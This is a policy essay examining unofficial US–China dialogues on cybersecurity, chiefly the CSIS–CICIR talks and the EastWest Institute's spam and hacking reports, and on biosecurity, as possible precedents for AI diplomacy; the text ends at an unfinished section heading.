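# Unofficial US–China dialogues on cybersecurity and biosecurity as precedents for AI

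## What are unofficial US–China dialogues?

Unofficial US–China dialogues are meetings in which American and Chinese experts, sometimes joined by serving officials, discuss security problems without negotiating for their governments. Think tanks, universities and science academies organise them. The two countries have discussed nuclear weapons at both official and unofficial levels since the late 1980s, according to the Chinese arms-control scholar Li (2011). Talks on cybersecurity and biosecurity came later and are an obvious place to look for guidance on how the two countries might discuss artificial intelligence (AI).

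The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, held one such meeting in Beijing on 30 August 2012. It brought together Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, and four Chinese scholars. A Chinese participant asked how propaganda fitted into cybersecurity, and an American replied that the internet is a marketplace of ideas. A Chinese expert called the American policy of answering a cyberattack with military force flawed and dangerous. Several complained that Americans criticise when they should persuade. The published summary, Carnegie's *Cybersecurity and Sino-U.S. Relations* (2012), attributes every remark to an unnamed speaker, such as "one U.S. expert" or "a Chinese scholar".

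### The three tracks

Diplomats sort meetings into "tracks", according to who attends, whom they speak for and what they can promise.

Track I is official diplomacy, in which diplomats, ministers or heads of state speak for their governments and can commit them. Track II brings together private experts, such as academics, retired officials and people from companies. They speak for themselves, and the most they can promise is to argue for an idea when they get home. In Track 1.5, a private institute hosts, and serving officials join the experts without formally representing their governments. These officials can't commit their governments either, but they know roughly what their ministries would accept, and they return to their government jobs the following week. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, both define the tracks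 in roughly this way. Painter's session was therefore Track 1.5, at least on the American side.

People often use "Track II" more loosely than the definitions do, for anything unofficial. In an interview for NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on the National Security Council, used the term for talks in which her own government was trying out ideas. Many Chinese institutes also have ties to the state, so a Chinese scholar without a government post may still speak with a ministry in mind.

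The best evidence on how Track 1.5 works comes from a dialogue on nuclear weapons, rather than cybersecurity or biology. American and Chinese experts, officers and officials met 22 times from 2004 to 2019, half the time in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the meetings. Participants from both countries later assessed the dialogue in *Taking Stock*, edited by Roberts (2020), and two Americans reviewed it separately in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020). All of them had taken part, and Santoro had helped to organise the meetings, so their assessments are probably somewhat generous, but they are also quite frank about what went wrong.

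### The working rules

Organisers set these rules so that people will depart from their talking points. The best known is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute. It lets participants use what they hear, but not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else was there. Carnegie was less strict in 2012, and its summary lists the speakers and discussants and omits only who said what. That probably gave Painter little anonymity, because he was the only American speaker besides the moderator.

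"Off the record" is normally stricter and rules out any public use of the content, though practice varies here too. In the volume Roberts edited, Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes that the nuclear meetings were closed to the media and ended with a brief news release that both sides had agreed on. The American organisers also posted short summaries on their websites. Santoro and Gromoll recall that the organisers began each round by reminding everyone that participants spoke in their private capacities and should not be quoted by name. Participants still did not treat this as permission to say whatever they liked.

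Some meetings aim to produce a joint paper, while others avoid one. At a 2019 arms-control meeting in Shanghai, Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, made no attempt to reach consensus and encouraged participants to disagree (Pugwash, 2019). A joint text gives outsiders something to inspect, but it takes time to write, and people tend to become careful again when they know their names will be on it.

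Candour develops slowly in these dialogues. In the nuclear talks, the Chinese participants at first arrived with prepared statements, and Santoro and Gromoll estimate that it took three to five years before the two sides trusted each other enough to speak frankly in the corridors. Much of the early effort went into vocabulary. To the Chinese side, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so Americans who spoke of strengthening it unintentionally alarmed them. Small groups and role-playing exercises helped more than plenary sessions.

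### What each side hoped to gain

One aim of participants was to learn the other side's red lines, the acts that would provoke a serious response. In 1962 neither Washington nor Moscow had made clear which missile deployments the other should avoid, and the Cuban Missile Crisis followed. In *Cybersecurity and U.S.-China Relations*, a Brookings Institution study, Lieberthal and Singer (2012) use that case to argue for discussing red lines in cyberspace. They add that the CIA and the KGB informally agreed on some things neither would do, even while stealing each other's secrets. One way to find red lines is a scenario exercise, in which each side says how it would react to an invented incident. The think tanks CSIS in Washington and CICIR in Beijing ran two on cyberattacks in 2011, according to *US and China engage in cyber war games* (Mail & Guardian, 2012).

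Unofficial talks also let a government float an idea without a minister losing face if the other side dislikes it. Beran gave NPR an example. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, the two countries' militaries stopped talking directly. American officials used unofficial meetings to explore at what level and on what topics the talks might resume, then took the results into formal negotiations. At their 2023 summit, Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military dialogue.

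The same episode shows a third use, keeping contact when officials have stopped talking. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, defined Track II as a way of filling the gap in official dialogue, according to *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, a page from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, is less hopeful, and told NPR that such talks can gain time and prepare the ground but cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

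The two sides wanted different things from the nuclear dialogue. Americans hoped to understand Chinese policy, about which Beijing published little, and to prepare for official talks. They learned a good deal. In 2008, for instance, Chinese participants revealed that their leaders were reviewing whether to keep China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The Chinese side wanted explanations of American plans, which it got, and pressed for an American acknowledgement that each country is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Official talks never followed, and Chinese participants eventually argued that the unofficial ones had made them unnecessary. The American sponsor withdrew its support in 2019, partly for that reason.

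An unofficial channel can reduce the pressure on governments to open an official one, though I doubt this fully explains the nuclear case.

 

Several Chinese participants wanted official talks too. Santoro and Gromoll report that one of them complained that Beijing "was not listening to us". Changing the format of the meetings might not have fixed that.

This stems from a disagreement about whether trust can grow from the bottom up. At the 2012 Carnegie meeting, a Chinese scholar said that Track II could build norms (shared expectations about how states should behave) from the bottom up. Another Chinese expert there said instead that relations on cybersecurity would improve if overall relations did. Roberts writes that in the nuclear talks, Americans argued that confidence among working-level experts spreads up to their leaders. The Chinese side answered that confidence has to start at the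 top, and cited the 1990s exchanges between nuclear laboratories, which ended in American accusations of spying. If the Chinese side was right, unofficial talks work best when relations are already good and the talks are least needed.

### Why cybersecurity and biosecurity differ

In cybersecurity, each government suspects the other of attacking it. Lieberthal and Singer describe how bad the distrust had become by early 2012. An American counterintelligence report had named China the "most active and persistent" source of intrusions into the United States. Chinese officials denied the charge and said China was the world's largest victim of cyberattacks, many of them from American computers. Many Chinese also thought the United States had an unfairly privileged position in running the internet.

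The difficulty of attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, made all this harder to settle. An attacker can take over a stranger's computer in another country and use it for the attack. Investigators may trace the attack to that machine without learning who controlled it. Even if they identify the person, they still have to show whether a government gave the orders. Because many people already blamed China, hackers elsewhere had a reason to route attacks through Chinese computers, and Chinese hackers could plausibly claim that someone had done so. At the Carnegie meeting, a Chinese scholar worried that a third party could start a crisis between the two countries in this way.

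Lieberthal and Singer thought that existing talks were far too small for the problem. Hundreds of American and Soviet specialists had dealt with each other on nuclear weapons, but far fewer American and Chinese specialists did so on cybersecurity. The two foreign ministries, which usually manage the relationship, had little expertise on the subject and little power over it at home. Lieberthal and Singer recommended starting with acts that both countries treat as crimes, such as child pornography, and considered an agreement on espionage unrealistic. In 2015, the two governments reached an agreement on commercial cyber-espionage, the theft of company secrets to benefit competing firms.

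Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to dangerous organisms, or their accidental release. For example, biosafety measures help keep laboratory workers from catching the viruses they study. Biosecurity means preventing people from stealing or deliberately misusing organisms, materials or biological knowledge. Both matter more with advances in synthetic biology, which uses engineering methods to design and build biological parts and organisms. Much of this work is dual-use, meaning the same technique may help one laboratory make a vaccine and someone else make a weapon.

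Natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and terrorists with pathogens threaten both the US and China, and the two sides can discuss these biosecurity risks without accusing each other. NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), a Beijing body that convenes arms-control experts, issued the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* after a Track II meeting in Beijing in November 2025. The statement put misuse by non-state actors first among its concerns.

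The contrast between cybersecurity and biosecurity has limits, because cyber criminals also threaten both countries and a government can suspect its rival of hiding a laboratory accident or a weapons programme. Still, cyber talks begin with one side accusing the other, whereas participants in biosecurity talks can usually postpone such accusations.

### What would make these talks a useful precedent

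A past dialogue is a good guide to AI talks to the extent that it addressed a similar problem. AI raises some of the same problems as both cybersecurity and biosecurity. American officials accuse Chinese companies of stealing from American AI models, while some participants in current unofficial talks told NPR they felt a sense of shared vulnerability. A dialogue about stolen secrets may therefore be of little help in planning talks about AI accidents, and vice versa.

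The participants should also be comparable. Retired generals and arms-control scholars could explain nuclear doctrine to each other, but much of the knowledge about advanced AI is held within companies. Roberts recalls that even the organisers of the nuclear dialogue struggled to find people with the right expertise when it turned to cyberspace and outer space.

Finally, there should be a result that an outsider can trace back to the talks. This is hard because the rules that let participants speak candidly also hide the evidence. Ideas pass from a meeting to a ministry through briefings, memos and private conversations. After one off-the-record dialogue convened by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), the American participants met senior Chinese officials in Beijing. This shows how ideas from the dialogue could have reached officials, but not whether any did. A convincing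 case needs a record of the idea in the unofficial talks before officials adopted it, some sign of who passed it on, and no simpler explanation for its adoption, such as a threat of sanctions.

"Result" can mean several things, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

- A document is the easiest to find. The NTI–CACDA statement is one, with seven recommendations and two signatures, but neither signatory can bind a government.
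- A changed policy matters more and is harder to prove. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that years of such talks made this possible. He was in a position to know, but he is also a participant judging his own work.
- A working channel is a line of contact that people actually use in trouble. Having a telephone number isn't enough. Segal, in *U.S. and China in Cyberspace*, an account of a 2012 dialogue in Beijing, found participants unsure how many hotlines linked the two countries. There were at least two, and Americans considered them basically useless.
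- A lasting relationship is one in which the same people keep dealing with each other after the money or the political goodwill runs out. In September 2020, months after the nuclear dialogue had formally ended, about a dozen experts from each country met online to go over what it had achieved.

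## What did the main think-tank dialogue on cybersecurity produce?

CSIS and CICIR, the think tanks that organised the 2011 scenario exercises, held the main unofficial US–China dialogue on cybersecurity. CICIR has links to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The two institutes met at least eleven times between 2009 and 2017, and officials from both governments usually attended. The meetings led to a joint paper and gave a small group of specialists a good grasp of each other's positions. Government decisions that resulted from the meetings are much harder to find.

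### How the talks began and who attended

The Chinese side proposed the talks in 2009 to counter growing American complaints about cyber-espionage, according to RAND's *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, which draws on nine rounds of the dialogue. That April, for example, the American press reported that hackers had broken into the F-35 fighter programme. Because the Chinese participants had come to answer the accusation of espionage, they had little reason to concede it, and they never do in the published accounts.

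The two institutes that organised the dialogue say in their joint paper that it began in 2009, but CSIS (2011), in a notice about the fourth meeting, says 2010. The dates probably differ because the first round took place in Washington in December 2009, according to RAND, and the series only got going the following year. After that, the participants usually met in Beijing in spring or summer and in Washington in early winter.

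The record of who attended is clearest for the fourth meeting, held at CICIR's headquarters. The American delegation included academics, technical experts and people from the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. The Chinese participants were CICIR researchers and representatives of the foreign ministry, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. More officials took part over the years, and RAND's writers thought "Track 1.5" was a more accurate label than "Track II".

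Zhu Qichao (朱启超, 2014), who directed a strategy centre at a Chinese military university, describes the officials as less involved. In *中美网络安全战略博弈*, an article on the US–China strategic contest over cybersecurity, he calls the series Track II and writes that officials attended as observers. He lists the topics as mutual trust, international norms, police cooperation against cybercrime, and new threats.

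James Lewis of CSIS, who had previously worked at the State and Commerce departments, led the talks on the American side. He also advised the 2010, 2013 and 2015 United Nations expert groups on information security, according to his biography on The Cipher Brief, an American security news site. He could therefore have carried ideas from the unofficial talks into official ones, though he may not have done so.

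Most of what outsiders know about the later rounds comes from Adam Segal, a specialist on China and cybersecurity at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank. He reported on the June 2012 round, then described the tenth round in CFR's *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) and a further round that November in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (2017). The November round appears to be the last on the public record. Segal named no speakers, because the rules forbade it.

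| Round | Date | Place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2009 | Washington | RAND |
| 4 | 30–31 May 2011 | Beijing | CSIS |
| 5 (inferred) | December 2011 | Washington | Mail & Guardian |
| 6 (inferred) | June 2012 | Beijing | Segal |
| 8 | May 2013 | Beijing (inferred) | RAND |
| 9 | February 2015 | Washington | RAND |
| 10 | January 2017 | Beijing | CFR |
| 11 (inferred) | November 2017 | Not given | Segal |

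CSIS and CICIR met much less often after 2013. They held eight rounds of the dialogue in its first three and a half years and three in the next four and a half.

### The scenario exercises of 2011

CSIS and CICIR tried exercises similar to the role-playing that had helped in the nuclear talks. Lewis described two exercises to the Guardian. In Beijing in June 2011, each side had to say what it would do if it were attacked by a sophisticated computer virus modelled on Stuxnet, which had disabled centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. This exercise may well have been part of the fourth meeting, which ended on 31 May. In Washington in December, each side had to say how it would react if it knew the attack had come from the other.

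"The first one went well, the second one not so well," Lewis said. He did not report either side's answers, but the difference is understandable, because in the Beijing scenario both delegations could take the role of the victim. In the Washington scenario, each had to treat the other as the attacker and accept that someone had correctly traced the attack, which Chinese participants generally doubted was possible.

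Two other outlets retold the story differently. International Business Times' *U.S. And China Hold Secret Cyber War Games* attributes the virus to the other country in both exercises. Army Technology, a trade publication, distinguishes the two scenarios but attributes the second attack to the other side. The Guardian's wording was looser, and an attack launched "from the other side" could come from a computer in China that the Chinese government does not control. That difference matters greatly to a government deciding whether to retaliate. The Guardian's version is preferable because the other two are summaries of it, not independent evidence.

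The accounts also differ on who took part in the games. The Guardian reported that the players were State Department and Pentagon officials and their Chinese counterparts, and that the format gave people from American intelligence agencies some informal contact. Army Technology reported that US intelligence agencies and Chinese military officials conducted the games. The State Department and the Pentagon would not say which of their officials took part.

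Lewis said that CSIS coordinated the exercises with both departments and that officials "start out as observers and become participants". He said much the same happened on the Chinese side. Zhu still described the officials as observers in 2014, perhaps because that was their formal status even when they joined the discussion.

In his January 2017 report for CFR, Segal objects that the press inaccurately called these sessions "war games". He describes them as conversations about how each side would likely respond to a cyberattack and what cooperation it would expect from other states. By his account the two sides don't compete, so the correction is fair, although Lewis himself used the phrase "war games" when he spoke to the Guardian.

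### The joint paper of June 2012

CSIS and CICIR published a joint paper after six formal meetings and several informal ones. Rosenzweig's *US-China Cyber Dialogue* reproduces the introduction. The two institutes wrote that they wanted to reduce misperceptions, clarify how each country organises and approaches cybersecurity, and find areas for cooperation, including norms and confidence-building measures (practical steps that lower the risk of misreading the other side). They sorted the issues into "Areas of General Agreement" and "Unresolved Areas".

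*U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* (Lemos, 2012) gives the fullest account of the dialogue's substance, based on a summary of the June meeting and an interview with Segal. The two groups agreed that both countries had an interest in restricting the use of cyber-weapons (programs built for attack) and would gain from cooperating more fully to secure cyberspace. They acknowledged serious obstacles to both.

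The discussion of cyber-weapons shows the limits of the agreement. RAND's writers recall that Chinese participants tended to treat these weapons as an arms control issue. They asked what counts as a cyber-weapon, and whether states should ban those that cannot tell military targets from civilian ones. They also asked whether anyone could build an equivalent of taggants, the markers that manufacturers put in explosives so that investigators can trace them. These were sensible questions that any restriction would have to answer, but the participants don't seem to have found answers. Zhu complains that the two countries' talks on cybersecurity spent much time on definitions and little on substance, and that their scholars still understood the terms differently after many exchanges.

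The two sides also discussed attacks by third parties, the danger that a Chinese scholar had raised at the Carnegie meeting. Their interests coincide here, since neither wants a third party to start a conflict between them. The remedy would be a way to ask quickly whether the other government is responsible. Lemos thought the lack of crisis channels might be one of the more manageable problems, but Segal told him that China faced significant domestic obstacles to creating an effective channel and to letting foreign police forces cooperate.

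Supply-chain security was harder. Each side worried that the other might hide backdoors, or secret means of access, in the equipment it sold. According to RAND, the Chinese participants saw no basis for the American worry and thought China depended far more on American technology than America did on Chinese technology. They pointed out that China's credit-card and airline-reservation systems ran on American computers and that its offices used Microsoft software. They also remembered a 2008 Microsoft upgrade that had made many Chinese screens go dark.

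In the largest disputes, the Americans wanted China to crack down on people who stole intellectual property from American companies, while the Chinese wanted the United States to give up some of its control of the internet and stop militarising cyberspace. Segal thought neither country was likely to yield. These disputes reflected a disagreement about what cybersecurity covers. American officials mainly meant protecting computers and networks, whereas Chinese officials also worried about the effect of freely flowing information on political stability.

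The groups did not agree to limit any kind of espionage. According to RAND, the Chinese participants understood why Americans objected to commercial cyber-espionage but would not discuss whether it was illegitimate, given that states routinely spy on each other for national security. The Americans needed a distinction between commercial and national-security espionage because their own agencies spied too. Lewis, writing for the website China-US Focus, called economic espionage "the core issue" and predicted that tensions would grow until China brought it under control. The dialogue he led produced a few very general agreements, but none on economic espionage.

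### What the participants told each other

RAND's writers judged that the nine rounds up to 2015 showed more continuity than change. Most participants repeated their opening positions. The Chinese side's confidence that the country could cope with the internet's effects on its society did shift, and its participants came to link American complaints about hacking less often with their own complaints about American support for dissident material online. Positions may have moved slowly partly because the two countries cared about the subject to different degrees. A Chinese interviewee told RAND's writers in 2015 that cybersecurity might be among Washington's top five issues with China, but only in the top ten or even the top twenty for Beijing.

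Attribution came up repeatedly. RAND reports that the Chinese could not trace attacks very well themselves and did not trust American claims to have done so. This made them suspicious when the United States reserved the right to respond to a cyberattack. In January 2017, the Chinese participants were unconvinced by the US government's public claim that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee. Segal thought their doubts might partly reflect limited technical ability, but he added that Beijing has a strategic interest in playing down Washington's ability to trace attacks. The doubts also had some basis, since many independent security specialists found the technical detail in the American report thin.

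Some Chinese participants were interested in having a neutral third party investigate attacks, an idea that RAND had discussed. Few other specific proposals seem to have drawn interest from the other side. Some also criticised the American response to the hacking as late and too weak to deter anyone. One asked, in effect, why a threat to democratic institutions had led only to sanctions and the expulsion of a few diplomats. The complaint was strange coming from a delegation that doubted Russia's guilt, but it was useful to the Americans, who could learn how their signals looked to a government they also hoped to deter.

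On norms, the Chinese side's main complaint in 2012 was that the United States had been silent about the International Code of Conduct for Information Security, which China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had circulated at the United Nations. The United States had said it wanted to develop norms with other countries, so the Chinese participants asked whether it liked anything in the code. Lemos explains that the answer was probably no, because the code would have weakened the American position in managing the internet and treated information, possibly including free speech, as a security matter.

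By November 2017 the problem was a different one. The UN's group of governmental experts, which had issued agreed reports in 2013 and 2015, had failed to produce one that June. The experts had disagreed about how international law applies in cyberspace, including the right of self-defence. In the dialogue, Chinese speakers suggested several ways forward:

- a General Assembly resolution on what the group had already achieved;
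- a new UN forum open to more countries;
- another round of the existing group;
- a cyber version of the UN committee on outer space, whose work had led to the Outer Space Treaty.

Segal thought Washington could accept only another round of the existing group. Washington did not want a treaty, and he expected a larger forum to be unworkable because the group had failed after growing from 20 countries to 25. A Chinese representative played down the failure and put agreement in the group at "90 or even 95 percent". The Chinese side also warned about an American plan to work with smaller groups of "likeminded" partners. It could accept parallel processes, but not ones that replaced the UN. An American official would have learned from this session which options China might support and roughly how much it minded being left out.

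The talks were much less productive on military operations. In November 2017 the Americans wanted to discuss thresholds, signalling and how to keep a cyber conflict from turning into a shooting war. They asked whether articles in Chinese military journals reflected official thinking. The Chinese side told them to limit their reading to official documents, such as the white paper on military strategy, which Segal says gives no guidance on these questions. The US military seemed willing to begin with a "gentle agenda" of objectives and missions. The Chinese answered that the two countries should make full use of their existing platforms.

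Segal attributes the reluctance to lingering Chinese anger over the 2014 American indictments of five PLA officers for hacking. That was surely part of it, but the reluctance predated the indictments. When Americans asked for more transparency in June 2012, the Chinese replied that transparency is difficult for the weaker side. A country that thinks it is behind may gain from keeping its opponent unsure of what it can do. Chinese participants had also cited China's lack of an announced counterpart to US Cyber Command as proof of its peaceful intentions, which would have made a detailed discussion of Chinese cyber operations awkward. Without the indictments, the conversation might have been easier to start, but the PLA might not have been much more forthcoming.

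At the same meeting, the Americans raised the 2015 agreement on commercial cyber-espionage. Security companies had reported a large fall in commercial hacking after the agreement, but newer reports described Chinese operators targeting dual-use technologies, which it might not cover. The Americans said they were worried about "backsliding" and wanted China to respect the agreement's spirit as well as its letter. Segal took this as a mild warning and heard no Chinese reply. An unofficial meeting suits such a message because a government can express displeasure early without making a formal accusation.

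### Did any of this change what governments did?

Both institutes put their names to the joint paper. Segal and CICIR's Tang Lan, from the same circle, also wrote a chapter on managing conflict in cyberspace for a report published by the American research institute NBR (2016). Neither text could bind a government. The chapter examines how each country perceives the other's interests. In a summary carried by CFR, Segal notes wide gaps on internet governance and supply-chain security.

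The institutes claimed considerably more in their 2012 joint paper, writing that their agreements had "directly promoted" cybersecurity cooperation between the two countries. Rosenzweig quotes no example, and one is hard to find. The governments didn't decide to create the most obvious candidate, their official working group on cybersecurity, until April 2013, ten months after the paper. Zhu does record an earlier success, a joint police operation in August 2011 against a very large Chinese-language pornography site, but he credits it to the governments' own liaison group on law enforcement.

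Segal's impression of the June 2012 meeting was much less positive than the joint paper's account. He found little clarity about what the two sides could do to build trust. Chinese analysts named crime and the protection of critical infrastructure as possible areas for cooperation, but added that conditions might not be right for moving forward. This casts doubt on the idea that six rounds had already promoted cooperation directly, since participants would then be expected to have examples.

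The weaker claim that the talks helped prepare the way for the official group of 2013 seems more plausible, since four years of informal dialogue came first. But an article in China-US Focus lists several such dialogues, including work by the University of California at San Diego and the EastWest Institute. It also lists almost a decade of UN discussions and a 2011 agreement between the two presidents that cybersecurity was an important bilateral issue. With the presidents already interested, officials might well have started talking without CSIS and CICIR. Similarly, Lewis could have used his role at the UN to carry ideas from the dialogue into the expert groups, but both governments could put their views to the UN directly.

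The dialogue was limited as a working channel because it met only once or twice a year, while a cyber incident can unfold in hours. The participants recognised this, and Segal's main conclusion from June 2012 was that governments needed official contact points and crisis procedures. Officials later set up an email contact point through their own talks, which is at least consistent with that advice.

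The dialogue has a poor record of keeping people talking when official contact broke down. RAND links the long gap after May 2013 to the start and end of the official working group, which first met that July. China suspended the group in May 2014 because of the indictments. CSIS and CICIR did not meet again until February 2015, so for about nine months neither forum was operating. Zhu had noticed that after think tanks try out a subject and government agencies take it over, the unofficial talks tend to stop. He wanted official and unofficial talks to run side by side, so that the unofficial ones could continue when governments suspended the official ones.

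The relationships outlasted any particular arrangement. CSIS and CICIR resumed meeting after the indictments, and they met both before and after the change from Obama to Trump. Segal attended in 2012 and was still attending in late 2017. In January 2017, Chinese participants and others in Beijing asked him several times whether the new administration would continue the official talks. He hoped it would, and thought the unofficial dialogue would matter even more if it did not.

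## What did the smaller, more technical cyber dialogues produce?

Other American institutes worked on narrower subjects than CSIS and CICIR did. The EastWest Institute, a New York nonprofit, worked with a Chinese industry body, first on spam and then on hacking. Harvard's Belfer Center simulated an attack on infrastructure with a Beijing institute, and the Carnegie Endowment wrote a joint paper with Shanghai scholars on cyber threats to nuclear command systems. Some of these projects produced much more specific advice than the CSIS–CICIR joint paper, but there is little evidence that anyone followed it.

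### Why the EastWest Institute began with spam

Around the start of 2010, after consulting both governments, the EastWest Institute opened talks with the Internet Society of China. Cox and Crocker (2004) point out in *China Anti-Spam Workshop* that the Chinese society, despite its name, is not part of the global Internet Society. Karl Rauscher, the institute's chief technology officer, led the American team. Zhou Yonglin, director of the Chinese society's network security committee, led the Chinese team. He also ran operations at China's national computer emergency response team, so dealing with real incidents was part of his job.

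In Dark Reading's *U.S., China Team To Fight Spam*, Rauscher explains that the two countries distrusted each other so much that they had to start with a goal they clearly shared. He calls spam a "stepping stone" to larger subjects. Neither government had any reason to defend spam, which made up about 90 percent of email, often carried viruses, and earned money for people who ran botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

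Spam also suited the Chinese participants because they had progress to report and a complaint to raise, whereas in talks on espionage they mostly had to answer accusations. China had recently cut the amount of spam it sent abroad. In M3AAWG's *First China-U.S. Effort to Fight Spam* (2011), a joint release with an industry group that fights online abuse, Rauscher gave this as one reason for choosing the topic. The complaint came from Chinese providers. According to notes by the Mutual Internet Practices Association on contacts in 2004, American networks were blocking large ranges of Chinese internet addresses without warning or recourse, which hurt ordinary users and innocent businesses.

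### How the two teams wrote the spam report

*Fighting Spam to Build Trust* (Rauscher and Zhou, 2011) lists 19 Chinese and 13 American contributors. The Chinese came mostly from the society and from companies such as Tencent, Sina and China Telecom. The Americans included engineers from Google, AT&T and Comcast, along with several academics. None spoke for a government, although both team leaders periodically briefed officials at home. The teams held about 50 meetings, some online and others in cities from Beijing to Orlando.

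They agreed to define spam as electronic messages that are uninvited, sent in high volume and widely distributed, regardless of content. Excluding content from the definition was probably important, because the Chinese experts had raised content that may cause "social instability", and the two countries disagree about whether that is a security problem. The disagreement did not entirely go away. Rauscher and Zhou wanted to reduce messages that are illegal where they are sent or received, and Chinese law forbids much political speech that American law protects.

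The teams then went through more than a hundred possible changes to reduce spam. The Chinese scored each idea from 0 to 9 for its merit in theory and in practice, and the Americans scored it from 1 to 10 for desirability and effectiveness. The teams kept an idea only if it scored above the midpoint on all four scales. This effectively let each side veto the other's proposals without having to argue against them.

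Rauscher and Zhou ended with two recommendations. The first was that email and internet providers in both countries, and their peers elsewhere, should set up a forum for regular cooperation against spam. The second was that providers and governments should develop and voluntarily adopt a set of best practices, starting with 46 that the teams had agreed on. Several of these are specific enough for an engineer to carry out:

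- Providers should consider blocking port 25, the channel that mail servers use to pass messages to each other, for ordinary customers. Botnets use it to send spam straight from infected home computers.
- Providers should run feedback loops, in which the company receiving a message reports back when users mark it as spam.
- Network operators should cooperate across borders to block providers that lease internet addresses to spammers.

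Others are vague, such as advice that governments and providers consider policies to reduce the motivation to send spam.

Many of the American experts were surprised that their Chinese counterparts did not look first to government for a solution. The Chinese thought companies could act faster, though they doubted that voluntary measures would work without penalties. They also found that the Americans knew much less about Chinese internet companies than the Chinese knew about American ones, and thought this partly explained why some American anti-spam groups treated Chinese addresses unfairly.

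### Did network operators adopt the practices?

No operator appears to have said publicly that it adopted a practice because of the report. Rauscher and Zhou included only practices that at least one organisation already used, which was a sensible test of whether they were workable but makes the report's influence hard to prove. An operator that began blocking port 25 in 2012, for example, may have got the idea from another source.

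China's falling spam figures don't show whether the report reduced spam, because most of the fall came before it. *China starts to clean up its act* (Martin, 2011) says that China had regularly been among the top five sources of spam two years before, but by March 2011 Cisco ranked it 18th and Sophos 20th. The steepest drop came towards the end of 2009. China had started its own anti-spam initiative in 2006 and had since tightened the rules on registering internet domains and sending email. In Computerwoche's *China cleans up spam problem*, a security expert named Wisniewski guesses that the controls were "probably more about censorship than about stopping spam". Many of the spammers seem to have moved to other countries, such as Russia.

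There is more evidence of follow-up on the proposed forum. Michael O'Reirdan, who chaired M3AAWG, told Dark Reading that the EastWest Institute could reach Chinese internet providers that his members had found hard to contact. The institute said in a 2011 news release, which has the same title as the report (*Fighting Spam to Build Trust*), that a group at its London summit that June would discuss how to set up the forum. In 2013 the institute gave M3AAWG an award, partly for its outreach to China and India.

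But four years after the award, Asian participation still looked thin. In *M3AAWG @ APNIC Cooperation SIG* (Sowell, 2017), an adviser to the group told a meeting in Taiwan that the group had too many American voices and not enough from Asia and the Pacific. Latin America had its own regional working group by then, and Africa had drafted a charter for one. The slide for Asia and the Pacific had a question mark after the proposed group's name. Chinese and American engineers may well have kept in touch privately, but the inclusive forum that Rauscher and Zhou wanted doesn't seem to have appeared.

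Rauscher and Zhou also overstate the novelty of their work when they call it the first joint effort by Chinese and American experts on a major cyberspace challenge. CSIS and CICIR were already meeting. The Chinese society had held workshops on spam with foreign specialists in 2004, and China's government had joined an international enforcement plan against it the following year, as Virus Bulletin's *World's second largest spam-producing country signs up to anti-spam plan* (2005) records. The EastWest Institute added sustained contact between the people who ran the networks.

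### From spam to hacking

The two institutes then spent two years studying hacking. In November 2013, at a summit in Silicon Valley, they released the executive summary of a second report by Rauscher and Zhou, *Frank Communication and Sensible Cooperation to Stem Harmful Hacking*. According to the EastWest Institute's *Harmful Hacking and Other Cyber Challenges* (2013), The New York Times editorial board had recommended the earlier spam report to Obama and Xi before their first meeting that year.

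The second report makes ten recommendations, most of them different from those in the first. Route Fifty's *Can't the United States and China just get along in cyberspace?* (2013) gives an independent account. Rauscher and Zhou did not discuss who was attacking whom or ask either country to stop. They suggested judging each country by whether it followed its own stated policy. They wanted to separate critical humanitarian systems from military targets online, much as the laws of war protect hospitals. They also advised both countries to accept that spies would go after national-security targets in cyberspace, as they do elsewhere, and to defend their systems properly instead of complaining after a breach.

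This is reasonable advice, but it does nothing about the theft of company secrets, which was Washington's main complaint.

The tenth recommendation is closest in spirit to the spam report. Rauscher and Zhou proposed joint industry working groups, with a neutral technical facilitator, to prepare for, respond to and analyse international incidents. They argued that talks between governments alone would be slow and offer fewer solutions. One of their measures of success, that "harmful hacking is reduced", would be very hard to check because nobody can count intrusions that the victims never notice. Spam was easier to measure, since security companies could roughly rank countries by how much they sent.

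The two reports also differ in who could act on them. A provider can block port 25 on its own, but protecting hospitals from cyberattack needs a commitment from armed forces and intelligence agencies, which had not taken part as institutions in either project. It is unclear whether companies ever formed the working groups, and no government is known to have adopted the other proposals because of the report.

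The trust that Rauscher and Zhou gained working on spam evidently carried over, since they finished a second and more awkward report together. The argument for starting with easy subjects is that people who work on a shared problem come to trust each other, and that their trust then helps the two countries deal with problems on which they disagree. The spam project supports the first claim, but the second is doubtful, because an engineer at Tencent who finds an engineer at Comcast honest and competent has learned very little about what American intelligence agencies will do.

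The indictments of the five PLA officers came six months after the hacking summary, and a small unofficial project could not fairly be expected to have prevented them. But trust among engineers can affect decisions about espionage only if it reaches the people who make them, and the team leaders' briefings to officials were the only visible way for that to happen.

### The Belfer Center's scenario exercise

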